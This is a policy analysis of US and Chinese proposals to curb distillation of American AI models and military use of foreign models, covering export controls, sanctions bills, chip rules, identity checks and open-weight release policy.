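On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access to a model through a website, an app or an API. The draft would therefore settle whether China's export controls cover such access, a question that remains open under US rules.

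The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

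The rules would not affect the PLA, because they concern exports. Under Chinese law, an American contractor could keep a copy of Qwen it had already downloaded, and the Pentagon employees who tried DeepSeek's chatbot would not have needed Beijing's permission. American access to future open-weight models is less certain, because if Alibaba needed even a simplified licence to release a new Qwen abroad, Chinese officials could delay or refuse it.

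## Which further measures are proposed, and what would each achieve?

Most proposals in Washington target Chinese companies that copy American models, rather than armed forces that use them. Such measures would affect the PLA mainly through the Chinese models it buys. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each measure would hinder a rival armed force on four routes to foreign AI. The effects in the last column would be delayed, because slowing Moonshot or DeepSeek would affect only their future models, and the PLA would keep the ones it has.

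| Measure | Downloading American open weights | Using closed American models | Distilling American models | Buying Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | None | Moderate | Moderate | Small |
| Identity checks required by law | None | Moderate | Moderate | Small |
| Entity List additions | None | Almost none | Small | Small |
| Sanctions under emergency powers | None | Small | Moderate | Small |
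| Licences for remote access to models | None | Small | Small | Small |
| Tighter chip controls | None | None | Small | Moderate |
| Limits on American open-weight releases | Small | None | Small | None |
| Promotion of American open models | Could help the PLA | None | Could help Chinese developers | Almost none |

No proposal would do much about downloads of American open-weight models, because the PLA can replace any current one with a Chinese model. New legal bans would also do little about closed models, because developers already refuse Chinese military customers but have difficulty recognising them.

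Stopping distillation would probably also bring only a limited gain. If training on American models' answers keeps Chinese models about two months closer to the frontier, a measure that stopped half of this distillation would delay each new Chinese model by roughly a month.

### The April memorandum

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. In it, he promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign offenders accountable. Fudan University scholars acknowledge in their critique that Kratsios also accepted that legitimate distillation is essential to the AI industry. The memorandum created no offence, penalty or licence requirement.

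The administration then responded mostly with publicity. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and to name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report cited by the Fudan scholars. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models. But by mid-October the administration had put no company on the Entity List for distillation and had no comprehensive policy against it, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

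Zhou describes a change Anthropic made to its own product, a function called "preserved thinking" that stops users from editing a conversation's history and so makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. It applies to every user, including those the company has not identified.

The Fudan scholars object that the memorandum treats distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, as copying the model. They have a point, because a student model has its own parameters and may resemble its teacher only on some tasks. But Kratsios also complained about proxy accounts and evasion of access controls, and that complaint holds whether or not distillation counts as copying.

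### Sharing threat information

CNAS wants American developers, cloud companies and routing services to pool signs of distillation through an industry forum, because each may see only part of a campaign. It suggests borrowing a method internet companies use against terrorist material. Each company would convert a suspicious prompt into a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and add it to a shared database. Two companies that found the same code would know they had received the same prompt without having to share its text.

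Hashes should work fairly well against distillation, which often involves huge numbers of similar prompts. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single word changes, so the companies would need a type that gives similar codes for similar texts. A weapons engineer's prompts are mostly unique, so hashes would rarely match them. Shared account data would help more in that case, for example if a new account at one company used the same network address as a user banned by another.

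The main obstacle to companies sharing signs of distillation is their uncertainty about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress turned this into a legal protection in 2015. But that protection was designed for malware and break-ins, while a company that distils Claude uses a service that Anthropic sells. CNAS wants the two agencies to publish guidance that also covers sharing signs of distillation, as long as the companies do not share the content of prompts.

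Issuing guidance would take few resources, but it can only explain existing exceptions, and cautious company lawyers might still say no. The future of the 2015 law is also uncertain, because in February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House draft that would renew it again.

Competitors could also misuse such a channel to shut out customers or protect their market. The Fudan scholars make a similar complaint about the companies' existing cooperation. Limiting the channel to technical signs, with no exchange of prices or business plans, would reduce that risk, but the companies would still have a commercial interest in calling a customer's behaviour distillation.

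CNAS also wants the NSA to tell companies who is behind anonymous accounts and reseller networks. This is probably the most useful proposal against military users, because an intelligence agency may know that someone works for a PLA institute when their passport does not show it. But a developer that learned a customer worked for Chinese military intelligence would have to end the service, so an agency that wanted to keep watching that customer would have a reason not to tell the developer.

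The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October and sponsored by Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides, takes a milder approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

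Smaller American developers may need voluntary advice on stopping distillation, because they can seldom afford teams of investigators, even if Anthropic and OpenAI, which already want to stop it, do not. A common definition would also help with the other proposals, several of which depend on one.

Harrigan told Johnson that China can stay six to 12 months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much as the United States, then overtake it when the American market falters. Johnson reports no evidence for the percentages. Most recent measurements show a shorter lead, although some of the government's tests support six to 12 months.

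### Identity checks required by law

American developers currently decide for themselves whose identity to check. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers, but it left office without finalising the rule. The proposal covered rented computers on which customers run their own software, so it would probably not have applied to someone who only sent questions to Claude.

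CNAS proposes narrower measures than a general duty. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to advise companies on verifying business customers. The Commerce Department would put foreign routing services on the Entity List if they have poor identity checks and carry distillation traffic. Providers would also take extra care with any new intermediary that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one.

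Unlike company policies, a legal duty could bind the routing services between developers and users. If the law required these services to check their customers and keep records, a barred user would have fewer reputable ways to get access. A legal duty would also stop developers from attracting customers by checking them less strictly than their competitors do.

Stricter identity checks would mainly burden legitimate users, especially those without the right documents, and the small companies that would have to run the checks. Resellers already buy false identities, which is the best objection to the measure, but stricter checks would make those identities more expensive to replace after each ban.

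### Penalties for companies that distil

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would create a legal basis for penalties. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026. The State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would then have to decide formally whether to add each listed party to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions that freeze assets.

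On 15 November, when the bill was still not law, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Hansen argues that keeping American technology from Chinese companies would allow more time to develop AI safely. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) summarises the experts' objections in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The bill's definition of distillation relies heavily on terms of service, private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time. The public list could be based on AI companies' accusations without independent proof. The bill also lacks a clear protection for open-source developers and safety researchers. The suggested remedy is to punish only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

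These are good amendments. The bill already applies only to entities tied to a country of concern, so it would not list American academics who train a small model on GPT's answers, but it might list a Chinese university team that did the same for arithmetic puzzles. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 came without published proof, which also shows why the evidence matters.

The president would not need the bill to act. Just Security published a plan that uses existing powers in three phases.

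1. Commerce adds DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuses licences to supply them.
2. The president declares a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities. American cloud companies may no longer provide the three developers with computing for AI training, and the Treasury freezes the American assets of executives, engineers and proxy operators involved in the campaigns.
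3. If the distillation continues, the Treasury imposes full blocking sanctions on the developers themselves. These extend automatically to companies they own, and foreign cloud companies that keep serving them risk sanctions too.

Adding the three companies to the Entity List would mainly affect their access to chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers, and a listing would prevent the three companies from buying them under that policy. It would hardly affect their access to Claude, as Zhipu's case shows. Just Security recommends an exception for talks on AI safety, so that a listing does not end useful contact with Chinese developers.

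CNAS proposes starting the financial sanctions with the resellers. Its proposed emergency order would also forbid Americans to run AI models for named Chinese companies, which would settle whether such access is an export. A developer that unknowingly served a false account would still be hard to blame, so the order would mainly increase the risk for those who knew or should have known.

Blocking sanctions might change some developers' behaviour, because they would hurt companies that want foreign customers, banks and investors. The sanctions would also hurt Americans. According to Fudan University, the company behind the programming tool Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Cursor might be unable to negotiate a licence for a later version of Kimi, but a PLA unit could keep using Kimi.

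China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security considers this the more serious danger because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which many weapons need. The proposed response is to escalate slowly, tie each step to documented conduct and promise relief if the campaigns stop. This approach makes retaliation less likely but gives the companies time to finish training on the answers they already have.

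In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS proposed to Congress that it make intentional distillation a crime when it violates terms of service. This would add little against people in China, whom American prosecutors can seldom bring to trial. It also has the problem of turning a private contract into a criminal rule.

### Remote access and chips

By CNAS's reading, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let the Commerce Department require licences for access to models through an API as well as for rented chips. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate had not passed it by the end of June.

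A licence requirement would make little difference to a PLA engineer who gained access through a reseller. It would matter more to companies that have no policy of their own, and it would give officials a firmer basis than the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But if Commerce used the power broadly, it could do considerable harm, as customers found when they lost access to Fable that month.

Commerce has already acted on rented chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to the chips, which physically cross borders, so Commerce did not have to wait for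 Congress to give it power over services.

The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. The White House alleges that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years.

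The rule is unlikely to affect a user who sends a few thousand questions to a chatbot, because that takes very little computing. It could slow a developer that rents thousands of chips to train its next model. The PLA would then get that model later, whether or not the developer had trained it on Claude's answers.

Two other bills deal with chips and the machines that make them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved both on the same day as the distillation bill.

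- The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would limit China's access to the most critical chipmaking machines and parts and push allies to match American controls. The House Select Committee on China reported in April that China was still the largest market for such equipment.
- The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (H.R. 6322) would reward people who report smuggling and other breaches of export controls.

CNAS argues that chip controls also limit the value of distillation, because a developer needs computing power to train on the answers it collects and to run the finished model. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET argue that slowing China's commercial developers would also slow the PLA. They take no position on particular bills and acknowledge that procurement documents cannot show how much American computing will help the Chinese military.

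The strongest objection to chip controls is that they push China to build its own industry. Many PLA notices already require Chinese hardware, and the Fudan scholars expect American pressure to speed up Chinese innovation in the long run. Supporters of the controls usually reply that China has wanted its own chips for years and still can't make the best ones in large numbers. That is convincing for the next few years but much less so for the 2030s. Chip controls are still the measure most likely to slow the PLA's best models, because chips are harder to replace than Claude's answers. They would have less effect if Washington kept allowing H200 sales.

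### Should the United States limit open-weight releases?

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so supporters of restricting releases want the government to have a say beforehand. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models. The power to block models could presumably also be used to delay an open-weight release.

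Safeguards in open-weight models offer little protection against a determined user. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China write that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. An armed force could do the same to an American open-weight model.

Supporters of open models argue that restrictions deny an adversary only what it can't get elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took a similar view in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights yet. The argument is stronger now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Amazon withdrew Ergo, American companies and researchers would lose more than the PLA would.

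That argument would fail for an American model better than anything China publishes. A developer could deal with this case by holding back the weights of a new frontier model until Chinese models had probably caught up, which would take roughly three to eight months. The PLA would then usually gain little from the release. Hacking may justify a longer delay, because a few months' advantage matters more when attackers and defenders are looking for the same flaws.

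### American open models and the House report

In their joint report of 20 November 2026, the committees support more American open models. They investigated whether American strategy left companies with a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They concluded that the United States lacked a competitive alternative. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models and penalties for illicit extraction.

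These recommendations come from two Republican chairmen and have no legal force. The bill closest to them is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), who introduced it, says the Commerce Department would identify barriers to American open models and work with companies to promote their use. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports that the department would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

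Advice and publicity will not make American models cheaper. The committees found that state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would put cost ahead of security. If he is right, the initiative needs money for training models, or a developer willing to give away a model it could sell. Williams (2026) similarly warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States, having bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

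This aim conflicts with keeping American capability from the PLA. An American model good enough to win customers back from Kimi would also be good enough for a PLA laboratory, which could download it without breaking export law. Chinese developers could also distil it more efficiently than they can distil Claude, because they could read its full output probabilities.

The conflict becomes more serious the further the American model is ahead of the best Chinese one. If the two are equal, the PLA gains almost nothing and American companies gain a supplier they can trust more. If the American model is six months ahead, the PLA gains up to six months. Washington could therefore promote open models at or slightly above the Chinese level and keep the strongest ones closed, though American businesses would then sometimes find a Chinese model just as good.

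Rules against distillation may also hinder American open models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Developers that forbid all training on their models' answers make such work harder in the United States. A clear exception for open research would do little harm to security.

Another proposal would warn American buyers faster. A different CNAS report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is enough for basic tests but hardly enough to find hidden behaviour. Like the tracing standard, these assessments would protect Americans from Chinese models without affecting what the PLA can use.

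Beijing may itself reduce American dependence on Chinese models by restricting their release. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. The PLA would presumably keep its access while American companies lost theirs. That possible loss is a better argument for an American alternative than any harm the alternative would do to the PLA.

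### The Chinese reply and talks between governments

Chinese scholars see most of these measures as an attempt to protect American dominance. The Fudan paper accuses Washington of double standards because American academics trained Alpaca and Vicuna on data from GPT models, Cursor built on Kimi, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. It also argues that security concerns are becoming a tool to constrain rivals. Huxiu carried a translation of the CNAS report by the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng, whose editors describe American control of software, payments and satellite navigation as the basis of a hegemonic system. They cite the limits on Russia's use of American software after the invasion of Ukraine, and think widely used Chinese AI threatens that system.

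The charge of hypocrisy is strong when a company that trained on other people's books without permission calls training on its models' answers theft. Cursor is a weaker example because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use, whereas the companies that distilled Claude used accounts they were not allowed to have. The charge is weakest on military use, because a government may refuse to help a rival's armed forces however its companies got their training data. China would likewise be unlikely to want its best models used to plan American air strikes.

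The United States and China discussed AI at meetings in May and November 2024, but neither government's public account of those meetings mentioned distillation or one army's use of the other side's models. In May, at their first official talks on AI, in Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. In November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

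Chips are more prominent in the bargaining. McFaul and Bresnick noted in April 2026 that restrictions on computing might come up at the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing the following month. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI safety in September. Safety is easier to agree on, because both governments have reason to fear an open model that helps criminals, and neither has to admit that its companies or soldiers have done anything wrong.

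CNAS wants the State Department to tell Beijing and the developers exactly which conduct would bring sanctions. A Just Security article proposes lifting pressure in return for verifiable commitments to end distillation and dismantle the false accounts. American developers could check part of these commitments by watching whether the large campaigns stopped, though resellers would make the remaining traffic hard to attribute. A promise that neither army would use the other country's models would be much harder to check, because neither government can normally see what runs on the other's closed military networks.
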